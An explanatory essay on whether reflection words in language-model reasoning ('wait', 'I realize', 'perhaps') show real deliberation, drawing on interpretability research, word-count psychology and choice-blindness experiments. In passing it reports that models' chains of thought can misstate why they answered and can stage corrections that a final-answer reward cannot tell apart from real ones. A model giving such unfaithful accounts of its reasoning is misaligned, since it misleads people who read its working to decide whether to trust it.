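# Do words of self-reflection in AI output show that the model deliberated?

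## What counts as a marker, as deliberation and as evidence

Newer large language models, which are programs that generate text, usually write out their working before they answer a hard question. This working is full of expressions that people use when they think aloud, such as "wait", "hmm", "I realize" and "perhaps". In human writing, readers take these words as signs that the writer stopped, weighed something and possibly changed their mind. Models learned to write from human text, so they could in principle produce the words with or without such a process. Researchers disagree about how often the process occurs, which matters to anyone who reads a model's working to decide whether to trust its answer.

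The following passage is invented, but typical. Someone asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05, and a model writes:

> The journey takes 4 hours and 25 minutes. Wait, perhaps I should check that. I realize I counted an hour too many, because 9:40 to 12:40 is only three hours. So the journey takes 3 hours and 25 minutes.

The final answer is right, but the same text could have been produced in three ways. Most readers will assume that the model made a mistake, felt a doubt, then found and fixed the error, and something close to that may have happened. The model's internal state may instead have held the right figure before the first sentence, and the model may have written the mistake and the correction only because worked solutions often read that way. Or the model may have written "wait" without having registered any problem, and the word then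 made a check the most likely continuation.

### The words

A *reflection marker* is a word or phrase that conventionally signals thinking. "Wait", "hmm", "actually" and "hold on" signal that the writer is about to revise something. "Realize" and "understand" are *insight words*, and "because" and "reason" are *causal words*; both names come from a word-count program that psychologists apply to human writing. "Perhaps" is a *hedge*, which weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. "I realize" suggests that an event has just happened, "because" suggests a link between a claim and the reason for it, and "perhaps" suggests uncertainty. Evidence that supports one of these suggestions may be irrelevant to the others.

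Researchers also choose their marker words differently, so two studies of reflection markers can count largely different words. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used "wait" and expressions for doing something again, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, chose words that often begin reflective sentences and appear more in reflective responses than in others. Their list includes "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe", but also "let", "using" and "we".

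*From Emergence to Control* counted every output that contained a listed word as a case of self-reflection. This is a practical way to sort many outputs, but reflection needs a definition that doesn't depend on those words. If the word "wait" made a passage reflective by definition, we couldn't test whether "wait" is a sign of reflection. A definition based on words would also miss reflection that occurs without them. Yu and colleagues found that models could still check and revise their work after the researchers had suppressed the markers.

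### The process

Philosophers have often described deliberation by what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes people weighing the considerations for and against the courses of action open to them. It also reports a common view that reasoning is a process that starts from some attitudes and forms or changes others. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey called deliberation "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action".

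*Deliberation* here means a process that weighs alternatives, that can change the current answer, and on which the final answer depends. A process that only ever considers one answer fails the first condition, and one that surveys the options when the result can no longer change fails the second. Dewey discussed a similar case, in which a person's end is so fixed that they foresee only what serves it. He called such deliberation irrational, whereas the definition here excludes it altogether once the end is completely fixed. A voter who compares two candidates after posting the ballot fails the third condition, because they weigh alternatives and may change their mind, but the vote does not depend on it.

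This definition of deliberation doesn't require consciousness. A chess program that compares several moves and plays the best one meets it, and some readers will find that too broad. But experimenters can look for each part of it. They can check whether a model's internal state carries more than one candidate answer, whether the leading candidate changes, and whether interfering with the process alters the result. There is no agreed test for whether the model experiences anything during this process. Readers who think real deliberation requires experience can take the word here to mean only comparing and choosing between answers, which doesn't change the evidence.

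### How a model comes to write "wait"

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, which Yu and colleagues set out, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Suppose that after "4 hours and 25 minutes" and a full stop only three tokens were possible, with a score of 2 for "So", 1 for "Wait" and 0 for "The". The formula gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the model were run many times from that point, it would write "Wait" in roughly a quarter of the runs.

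The formula works the same way wherever a score comes from. The score of "wait" can rise because of an internal signal that the sum is wrong, or because "wait" often followed similar sentences in the text the model learned from. Once the program has added "wait" to the text, the word is part of the input to every later step, so it can affect what follows even if imitation alone produced it.

The scores come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI capabilities and risks, describes in stages. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples. This produces a *base model*, which for text is one trained only to predict what comes next. Developers then refine it. They may train it on selected examples, including the outputs of a stronger model, which it learns to imitate directly. They may also use *reinforcement learning*, which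 makes rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the result.

In the usual version of that last method, as *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model trains on its own attempted solutions and is rewarded only for the final answer. The train passage would therefore earn the same reward whether the model caught a real mistake or staged one, as long as its final answer was 3 hours and 25 minutes. This reward doesn't directly favour a true "I realize" over a false one, but it could favour real correction indirectly if models that correct themselves reach more right answers.

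A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real responses, in which two systems try a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube". The other goes through the riddle line by line, proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settles on the coffee bean. But the system also writes that the pencil and the candle seem to fit well "because" being up high or being drowned is not key to how they are made or used, which is, if anything, a reason they fit badly. A reader can see that the text lists alternatives and reaches the right answer. It is harder to tell whether listing them led to that answer, especially when a reason given in the text doesn't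 support its own claim.

### Three questions that look like one

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares chains of thought to people thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Chalmers also cites evidence that chains of thought often misstate why a model gave its answer. Both can be true, since a step may feed into the result without describing it correctly. For reflection markers there are three things to keep apart:

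1. Does the marker coincide with a change inside the model?
2. Does the marker help produce the answer?
3. Does the marker predict a better answer?

Researchers often look for an internal change with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information, such as the coming answer, from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. The results so far are mixed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases read a model's decision to use a tool before it had written any reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found text that continued after the model was already confident of its answer, but they also found that backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probes registered large shifts.

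Researchers test whether the words help produce the answer by changing the text. If shortening or altering a chain of thought changes the answer, the answer depended on it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that such a test does not prove that the model used only the written chain, or that the chain records all the relevant computation. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that intermediate text seems to improve performance even though it has no meaning that a user can rely on.

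Prediction is the easiest of the three to test because it requires only transcripts and an answer key, but it provides the least evidence about mechanism.

The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the other two are no. For example, a model's confidence might drop sharply when it writes "wait", but the model might then return to the answer it would have given anyway. In that case, the word coincides with an internal change but doesn't affect the answer. If the drops occur mostly on hard problems, answers that follow "wait" may even be wrong more often than other answers.

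A model might write "wait, let me check" after every first answer, whatever its internal state, and the extra text might give it room for more computation. Deleting the phrase would then make the model less accurate. But the phrase wouldn't indicate any particular change in the model's internal state, and because it appears in every transcript, it couldn't be used to tell good answers from bad ones.

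A word can also predict correct answers even if nothing changes inside the model at that word and removing it would do no harm. For example, a model might write "because" mostly in geometry, since geometry textbooks use the word often, and might also happen to be good at geometry. Its answers containing "because" would then be right more often than its other answers.

Deliberation, as defined above, mostly concerns coincidence and help, because something has to be able to shift and the answer has to depend on it. It does not guarantee a better answer, since people who deliberate sometimes talk themselves out of a correct first thought. *Faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasoning matches what produced the answer, is a further requirement, because a model could really change its answer at "I realize" and then give the wrong reason for the change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in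 *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model.

Much of the public argument treats these questions as one. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to the name "thinking traces", which they say confuses people about what models are and how to use them. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presented the views of Subbarao Kambhampati and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. Kambhampati called the intermediate text "mumblings", which may help produce a useful answer whatever the words mean. Bubeck said that the model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI had released for a new mathematical proof. Kambhampati accepts that the models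 work and that the text can help them, so the dispute is over whether the text describes anything.

Quanta Magazine noted that the text OpenAI had released for that proof was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A *transcript* here means whatever text is available to a judge, which may be the full chain of thought, a summary like this one, or the answer alone. A "wait" in a summary may be there because of the summarizer.

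### How much a marker should move a reader

A marker that sometimes appears without deliberation can still be evidence of it. How strong the evidence is follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. For markers the rule reads:

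$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{deliberation})}{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{no deliberation})}$$

The prior odds are the odds before the reader sees the marker, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times as often the marker appears with deliberation as without it. For medical tests, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

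An invented example shows the effect of imitation. Of 200 transcripts, 100 have deliberation behind them and 100 do not, so the prior odds are even. If "wait" appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, the likelihood ratio is 3. The probability of deliberation given "wait" is 75%, since 60 of the 80 transcripts with the word come from the first group. If training on human working then teaches the model to write "wait" in 50% of the transcripts without deliberation, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability to about 55%. The word becomes much weaker evidence because it is now more common in the transcripts without deliberation, even though the deliberating transcripts have not changed.

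The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one transcript in ten involves deliberation, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and even the better ratio of 3 raises the probability only to 25%. The absence of a marker is also weak evidence in this example. With the original rates, a transcript without "wait" still has a one in three chance of coming from the deliberating group.

Several markers together can be weaker evidence than they seem. If "wait" and "I realize" each had a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader might multiply the ratios and go from even odds to a 90% probability that the model deliberated. Multiplying is valid only if the two markers appear independently of each other, both among transcripts with deliberation and among those without. If a model has learned them as a set phrase, the second marker adds almost no evidence to the first, and a passage full of such markers may be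 only slightly stronger evidence than a single "wait".

The two rates are hard to get for real models because no record shows which transcripts involved deliberation. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as a shift in a probe's reading or a mistake they have planted in the text, so the ratio they get is for the stand-in rather than for deliberation. Kou and colleagues compared how often "wait" follows steps with and without a planted arithmetic error, and found that reinforcement learning had raised both rates in one model. They conclude that the word's weight as evidence depends on the particular version of the model, and that anyone relying on it has to measure it in that version.

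## "Realize" and "because" in human writing

Much of the evidence that "realize" and "because" accompany thinking in people comes from experiments on *expressive writing*, which test whether writing about painful events improves health. *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process* (Pennebaker, 1997) describes the usual procedure. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, and everyone writes for 15 to 30 minutes a day on three to five consecutive days. One group writes about an emotional matter that has affected their lives and is told to "really let go and explore your very deepest emotions and thoughts". The other group writes about something superficial, such as how they use their time. Nobody comments on the essays. Over the following weeks or months, the researchers compare the groups' visits to the doctor, immune function, grades or mood. In several experiments,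 the people who wrote about emotional matters later went to the doctor less often than the others.

James Pennebaker and his colleagues wanted to know what distinguished the essays of the people who benefited. They first asked judges, who found those essays smarter, more thoughtful and more emotional, but the judges didn't agree with each other enough for the ratings to be very useful. The rating was also slow and expensive, and reading depressing stories tended to depress the judges (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010, *The Psychological Meaning of Words*). So Pennebaker and Martha Francis started work on a computer program to count words.

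### How the program counts

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that checks each word of a text against word lists for several dozen categories, including insight words and causal words. It reports each category as a percentage of all the words in the text, so a 400-word essay with 8 insight words scores 2% for insight.

For categories that call for judgement, research assistants collected candidate words for the lists from dictionaries, thesauruses and questionnaires. Three judges voted on each word, and two votes were enough to keep it or remove it. Three other judges then repeated the exercise, and in this second round agreement ranged from 93% to 100%. The judges were agreeing on whether a word like "realize" belongs under a heading like "insight", and they had no information about what any writer was thinking.

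Two invented sentences show what a count can miss:

> I realize now that I left him because I was tired of always being afraid.

> My sister says I left "because he never realized anything", which is brilliant of her.

Each sentence has 15 words, including one insight word and one causal word, so each scores 6.7% in both categories. The first writer reports an insight and gives a reason. In the second sentence, "realized" follows "never" and refers to someone else, and the reason is a quotation from the sister that the writer mocks. Tausczik and Pennebaker acknowledge that LIWC, which they call a probabilistic system, doesn't account for context, irony or sarcasm. For example, it codes "mad" as an anger word even in "I'm mad about him".

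A few errors of this kind may hardly matter in a long essay. They do more damage when they correlate with what is being studied, for instance if the most bitter writers are also the most sarcastic. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, object more generally that the program is meant to analyse a word's form and function in one step. "Because" can introduce an explanation, an excuse or an order ("because I say so"), and its form is the same each time.

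### The finding about health

In 1996 Pennebaker and Francis reported an experiment that linked changes in insight and causal words over the days of writing to changes in health. The better-known result came a year later in *Linguistic Predictors of Adaptive Bereavement*, for which Pennebaker, Tracy Mayne and Francis ran LIWC on the essays of 177 people from six earlier writing experiments. People whose use of these words increased from the first day to the last tended to have better physical health afterwards, but their mental health was not reliably better. The researchers then tried their models on interviews with 30 men whose partners had died, and the model based on change in these words predicted the men's distress a year later. The interviews extend the finding more than they confirm it, because the sample was small and distress is a mental outcome, which the essays had not reliably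 predicted.

It is easy to misremember this result as "people who use more insight words are healthier". The predictor was a change. As Smyth et al. put it in a later summary, the people who improved had started out with relatively few such words. Baikie, Wilhelm and colleagues (2006), in *Expressive writing for high-risk drug dependent patients in a primary care clinic*, give a formula for the change over four days of writing:

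$$\text{change} = 3d_4 + d_3 - d_2 - 3d_1$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_4$ are a person's combined scores for insight and causal words on each day, after the researchers have put both categories on a common scale. Someone who scores 2 every day, far above average, gets −6 − 2 + 2 + 6 = 0. Someone who rises from −1 through −0.5 and 0.5 to 1 gets 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 7, even though they used fewer of these words every day than the first person did.

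Pennebaker argues that the people who benefited began with poorly organized descriptions and ended with coherent stories. On this view, the rising count reflects a story that came together over several days. A single text gives a reader little evidence of such a change. An essay full of "realize" and "because" could come from someone who has just worked something out, someone who worked it out years ago, or someone who always writes like that. A model's chain of thought is usually a single text too, so the health finding doesn't establish what a high count in it means.

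### How large the benefit is

The words can explain a benefit of writing only if writing has one. Frattaroli's meta-analysis, *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006), combined 146 randomized studies of disclosing thoughts and feelings, mostly in writing, and found an average effect of r = .075. Here r is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. Squaring it shows that whether a person wrote about feelings or about something neutral accounts for about 0.6% of the differences in how people fared.

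An effect of this size can still be worth having, since the treatment takes only a few sheets of paper and perhaps an hour. But it doesn't always appear. Oh and Kim, in *The Effects of Expressive Writing Interventions for Patients With Cancer*, pooled 14 articles covering 1,718 patients and found a small effect on cancer symptoms but no significant effect on psychological or cognitive outcomes.

Both of these averages compare people who did the writing exercise with people who didn't, while the claim about "realize" and "because" compares people who did the exercise with each other. The benefit of writing could therefore be real and have nothing to do with insight words. Insight words could also go with better health among people the writing hadn't helped.

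### Whether the words explain the benefit

*Research Progress on Influencing Factors and Intervention Measures of Post-traumatic Growth* (2022), a review about patients with breast cancer, goes further than either possibility. It states that using causal and insight words makes the intervention more effective. It relies on an experiment with 52 people it calls adolescents, but they were Peking University students aged 18 to 30 who had reported more than three traumatic events.

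Half of the students wrote for 20 minutes about a traumatic event, and the other half wrote about an ordinary day. Immediately afterwards, they all filled in questionnaires on how meaningful their lives were and on *post-traumatic growth* (positive change after a trauma). The students who had written about trauma scored higher on both. If the writing worked through insight and causal words, the trauma essays should have contained more of them. The difference in word use between the groups was not reliable (p = .12, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in about 12% of such experiments even if the topic made no difference to the words). With 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the groups used these words equally often. But it also doesn't establish that writing about trauma increases their use, which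 the review's claim requires.

In both groups, students who used more insight and causal words reported more meaning in their lives, and those who reported more meaning also reported more growth. The link held even in essays about an ordinary day, which counts somewhat against the idea that the words reflect someone coming to terms with a trauma. The researchers suggest that people look for meaning in daily events as well, which may be true. But they didn't measure meaning before the writing, so students who already found their lives meaningful may have written in a more explanatory way. Each student also wrote only once, so this result is about how many such words people used, whereas the 1997 result was about an increase in their use.

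Results differ across other trials on whether expressive writing raises the count. *Expressive writing as a therapeutic intervention for people with advanced disease* (2019), a systematic review, describes one trial in which the writing group used more cognitive words. In another, causal words increased particularly among people who were told to write about stress with some compassion for themselves. The instructions alone may change which words people choose.

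In *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014) randomly assigned 121 patients who had recently had a heart attack to write on three days about either the heart attack or daily events from the year before it. Of these, 89 completed the study. Three months later, the patients who had written about the heart attack reported a better quality of life than the other patients, but they were not less depressed or anxious.

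According to the title, changes in language "mediate" the benefit, which normally means that the benefit comes about through them. Showing that would require evidence that the writing task changed the words, and that the changed words accounted for the difference between the two groups. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz showed neither. They looked only at the patients who had written about the heart attack, and found that those whose cognitive words increased more had also improved more, with a correlation of .32. That is barely statistically significant, since the threshold for 41 people is about .31. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about .01 to .57. Patients who were recovering well might also have found it easier to write reflectively by the third day, in which case the recovery explains the words.

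Baikie and colleagues found a correlation in the opposite direction. They asked patients at a clinic for drug users in Sydney to write about a recent stressful event on four days. The more a patient's use of insight and causal words increased, the more their depression tended to worsen, with a correlation of .589 on a scale where a higher score is worse. Their physical health tended to improve, with a correlation of .303 on a questionnaire where a higher score is better. This loosely resembles the older pattern of better physical but not mental health.

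This is weak evidence. Only 14 of the 53 people who joined finished the study, and there was no control group. With 14 people, a correlation must exceed about .53 to be significant, so only large correlations could reach significance. The researchers also tested four features of the writing against five measures of health. At the usual 5% threshold, we should expect one false positive by chance in 20 tests, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 64%. They found four significant correlations, so some may well be real, but these data don't show which. The same problem affects any study that searches all of LIWC's categories, where 80 tests would produce about four false positives.

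From the wider literature up to 2006, Baikie and colleagues cite five studies in which an increase in cognitive words was associated with better physical health and three in which it wasn't. They add that the link looked more consistent in healthy people than in patients. This tally is weak evidence because it counts small and large studies equally and leaves out unpublished results. The association probably exists in some groups of people, but its size and cause are uncertain.

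### Whether better health would show thinking

Even if the association were strong and every trial found it, it would only connect words with health. The argument that the words are signs of thinking also requires that people began using more of them because they were thinking the event through, and that thinking it through made them healthier. Doctor's visits and immune tests don't measure either of these.

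Someone who thinks hard about a bad situation and understands it better may feel worse. So the Sydney clinic's finding that depression rose along with insight words counts against the idea that using such words is good for people, but it is compatible with the idea that the words reflect real thinking. *Writing content predicts benefit from written expressive disclosure* (Niles, Byrne Haltom and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result, though the study didn't count insight words. Trained readers coded the essays of 50 people for whether the writers had discovered meaning in a stressful event. More discovery of meaning predicted more anxiety three months later, even after adjusting for initial anxiety. If both better and worse health fit the claim that someone was thinking, health is a poor test of that claim.

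The topic of a text also affects the count. In *My Sadness* (2019), 28 healthy people each wrote about positive, negative and neutral events in their lives, and they used significantly more insight words about the negative ones. People may think harder about bad events. They may also explain them by convention, since a reader who learns that someone lost a job expects to hear why. Either way, if two texts are on different subjects, the difference in their counts partly reflects the subjects.

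Researchers have nonetheless continued to treat the word counts as direct measures of cognitive processing. *Linguistic Predictors of Psychological Adjustment in Healthcare Workers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) used words such as "because" and "realize" to measure it. *The mediating effect of cognitive and emotional processing* (2022), a study of women who had experienced partner violence, did the same. Its title refers to cognitive processing, although the researchers measured word frequency.

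*Analytic thinking as revealed by function words* (Markowitz, 2023) tested what a different word index measures. This index compares articles and prepositions with storytelling words such as pronouns. Earlier research had found that students whose admissions essays scored high on it got better grades at the end of college, and had taken the index as a sign of deliberate, rational thinking, but nobody had checked what it measured. Across 500 participants and two samples of writing, its most reliable link was with *need for cognition*, a person's interest in thinking and motivation to do it, rather than with cognitive ability. People who enjoy thinking probably do more of it, so this finding doesn't discredit the index. But need for cognition is a lasting trait, whereas a reader who takes "I realize" at face value is inferring an event that took place while the writer was writing that sentence.

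### What defenders can reply

Psychologists who use these counts don't need to claim that every "because" marks a thought. Tausczik and Pennebaker say only that causal and insight words in a description of a past event "can suggest the active process of reappraisal". They support this with evidence that doesn't depend on health, a study of how people wrote about a painful breakup. The writers used more cognitive words, especially causal ones, about the breakup and its aftermath than about the time before. The researchers who ran it argue that people were using the words to build explanations for the parts that hurt most. The result fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people used more of these words because a reader would want the breakup explained.

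Pennebaker can also cite the judges, whose view of how well people had constructed their stories went together with the increase in insight and causal words. The program was therefore picking up something that human readers noticed too, and errors from sarcasm and quotation evidently didn't hide it. The judges' agreement is weaker evidence of what was going on in the writer's mind, since they had only the essay as well. Well-made stories contain words that link events to causes, and a writer can build one from an explanation they reached long ago, or even from a false one. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people give reasons for choices they never made.

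The closest thing to a direct test of thinking comes from research on *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. According to *Leisure Activities* (2026), a review of activities that may support cognition, Klein and Boals asked new university students to write for two weeks about their thoughts and feelings on starting university. Weeks later, these students' working memory scores had improved more than those of students who wrote about a trivial topic. In a second experiment, writing about a negative experience led to larger gains and fewer intrusive thoughts than writing about a positive or neutral one. Klein and Boals reported that students who increased their use of causal and insight words gained more. They suspected that unresolved worries take up working memory and that dealing with them frees it. Working memory is at least a mental ability, so this is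 better evidence than doctor's visits. But the memory test came weeks after the writing, and the link with the words is again a correlation among people who chose their own words.

Hevey and Wilczkiewicz suggest testing whether the treatment works better when patients are asked to use more positive and cognitive words. If it did, that would show that the words, or the effort of finding a use for them, help people. But asking for the words would also make them worse evidence about the writer, since patients would write "I realize" whether or not they had realized anything.

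To find out how good the evidence is in ordinary writing, researchers need a record of the thinking that doesn't come from the text. Varadarajan, Mahwish and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Language capture Cognitive Dissonance?* that language research usually lacks one, because it checks a computer's reading of someone's mental state against the opinions of annotators who couldn't observe that state either. They propose comparing language with behaviour. In their study, people talked about a recent decision and then took part in a decision experiment, so the researchers could compare how each person talked about deciding with how they decided. A similar test for "realize" would give people a problem, record when their preferred answer changed, and compare how often they wrote the word when their answer had changed and when it hadn't.

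## When people give reasons they did not have

To test whether words like "because" and "perhaps" separate real reasons from invented ones, researchers need explanations they know are invented. Studies of expressive writing can't provide these, because researchers don't know what led to the events people write about. Experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people don't notice they've been handed something they didn't choose, come much closer to providing them.

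In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 80 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs and had four seconds to decide on each. After six of the choices, the experimenter showed the chosen photograph again and asked for reasons. In three of these, the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs with a card trick, so the person saw the face they had turned down.

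People detected 27.5% of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. One person said that the woman "looks very kind" and was like a good friend. Some of the reasons could not have applied to the original choice. Johansson and colleagues give the example of a person who had picked the dark-haired woman but said, "I chose her because I love blondes."

### The word counts

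After setting aside the swaps that people had detected and losing a few recordings to technical problems, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. For roughly half, the experimenter asked for a reason and then said almost nothing, so the explanations were short, averaging 20 words. For the others, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked questions such as "what else did you think of?" for up to a minute, and the explanations averaged 97 words. The participants spoke Swedish, so the researchers wrote their own version of the LIWC method.

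Before their first experiment of this kind, they had predicted huge differences. Someone who makes up a reason on the spot should sound less sure and pause more often. They counted six common Swedish hedges, which mean "perhaps", "you know", "I suppose", "probably", "do not know" and "I think", along with pauses and many other features. These are some of the results, per 100 words:

| | Short, real | Short, swapped | Long, real | Long, swapped |
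|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hedges | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Filled pauses, such as "um" | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Silences over half a second | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Nouns | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

None of the differences in hedges or pauses was statistically significant, including the doubling of silences in short explanations. The only two significant differences were in the long explanations, where people used more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. The difference in adjectives need not be a sign that people were inventing reasons, because in the swapped cases they were describing a face they liked less.

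Both differences may also be flukes. The researchers made 47 comparisons between real and swapped explanations, enough to expect about two false positives. Neither difference is statistically significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons, and neither appeared in the explanations from the team's earlier experiment, where the noun count differed slightly in the opposite direction.

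Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, but their figures do limit how large it could be. For hedges in long explanations, the margin of error allows a true gap of up to roughly 0.9 per 100 words, or 4.5 in swapped explanations against 3.6 in real ones. Even with a gap that large, if a listener heard equal amounts of both kinds and picked one hedge at random, it would come from a swapped explanation only about 56% of the time. With the observed rates, the figure is 52%. For short explanations, the upper limit is higher, at about 60%. These limits are rough because they were calculated as if every explanation were independent, although each person gave several.

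The method was also sensitive enough to detect other differences. Using the same recordings and categories, the researchers found more than twenty significant differences between men's and women's explanations.

For quick choices between faces, then, hedges and pauses barely separate real reasons from invented ones. This finding doesn't extend to every reflection marker, because the researchers didn't count words like "because" or "realize" separately. Their closest measure was whether an explanation gave a reason for the choice in the present tense. Among the long explanations, 84% of those for real choices did, compared with 93% of those for swapped choices, a difference that just missed significance.

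The experiment also doesn't show that people use these words without having deliberated. Even in the swapped cases, the person had looked at two faces and picked one. The swap broke the link between that choice and the reasons given for it, so the counts test faithfulness more than deliberation.

In a commentary published with the experiment, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that the same process may produce both kinds of explanation, so that people work out their reasons afterwards even when nobody has swapped anything. A more modest version of the idea is that people asked about a photograph simply describe what they see in it. They would then sound the same in both cases, even if they could have recalled their real reasons with more effort.

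### Whether people know their own reasons

The claim that people work out their reasons afterwards is older than the research on choice blindness. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They proposed that people who are asked why they did something think about what usually causes such behaviour and name a plausible cause. Their answer will be right if the real cause happens to be plausible, but an outsider could guess it in the same way.

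In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things, such as a detergent. Each pair was meant to prompt a particular answer, in this case Tide. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair raised the average frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide", which may have been true without being the reason they named it.

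A third experiment compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. The researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage. But 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Those who had read it seemed to be reporting what anyone would expect such a description to do.

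Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And even when the researchers had found one influence on a choice, people may have been right to say that something else mattered more.

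*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises further objections. It describes Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective, and argues that their own experiments are open to *demand characteristics*, cues about how the researcher expects participants to respond. It also objects to their use of agreement between participants and outsiders, because the two would also agree if the participant knew the real reason and the outsider guessed it correctly. This objection is weaker for the Updike passage, where both groups were wrong.

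Nisbett and Wilson also said they hadn't shown that people can never report their mental processes accurately. They hadn't tried coaching people in introspection, for example, or interrupting them in the middle of a decision.

### What coaching changes

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried the coaching. They repeated the faces experiment with 30 people and added the coaching after one of each person's three swapped choices. The interviewer put the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the person return to the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what the person had looked at first, how they had looked at it and what came next, but never why they had chosen it. The person turned the photograph over only after this interview.

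After these interviews, people detected 80% of the swaps, against 33% when the interviewer only asked for a reason. They did better even though much more time passed between the choice and the second look. The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped and could have hinted at this, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked that interviewers suggested nothing about the faces. Many people who seem blind to a swap could apparently remember their choice with help.

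Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people's descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. This doesn't easily follow, because to detect a swap a person only has to remember which face they chose, and they can do that without knowing what made them choose it. Similarly, the shoppers who picked the stockings on the right presumably knew which pair they had picked without knowing why.

The coached descriptions also contained more language about the speaker's own thinking. People used verbs with "I" about twice as often (60 times per 1,000 words, compared with 28) and reflexive verbs, such as the French for "I ask myself", more than three times as often. Here, such language did accompany better memory. But the interviewer had spent half an hour asking people how they chose, and anyone who answers such questions will talk about themselves. The questions could explain the language even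 if people made up some of the details.

### People who noticed and said nothing

The term "choice blindness" implies that people who explain a swapped choice haven't noticed the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges this with two computer experiments. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the researchers swapped 8 of each person's 30 choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly picked out 84% of the swapped pairs after the researchers explained the trick. On average, their pupils also widened when they saw a swapped photograph, even when they said nothing about it. Wider pupils are a common response to surprise.

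Ten of the 41 never objected. Nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. These people still knew what they wanted, and they justified the picture because someone had asked them to.

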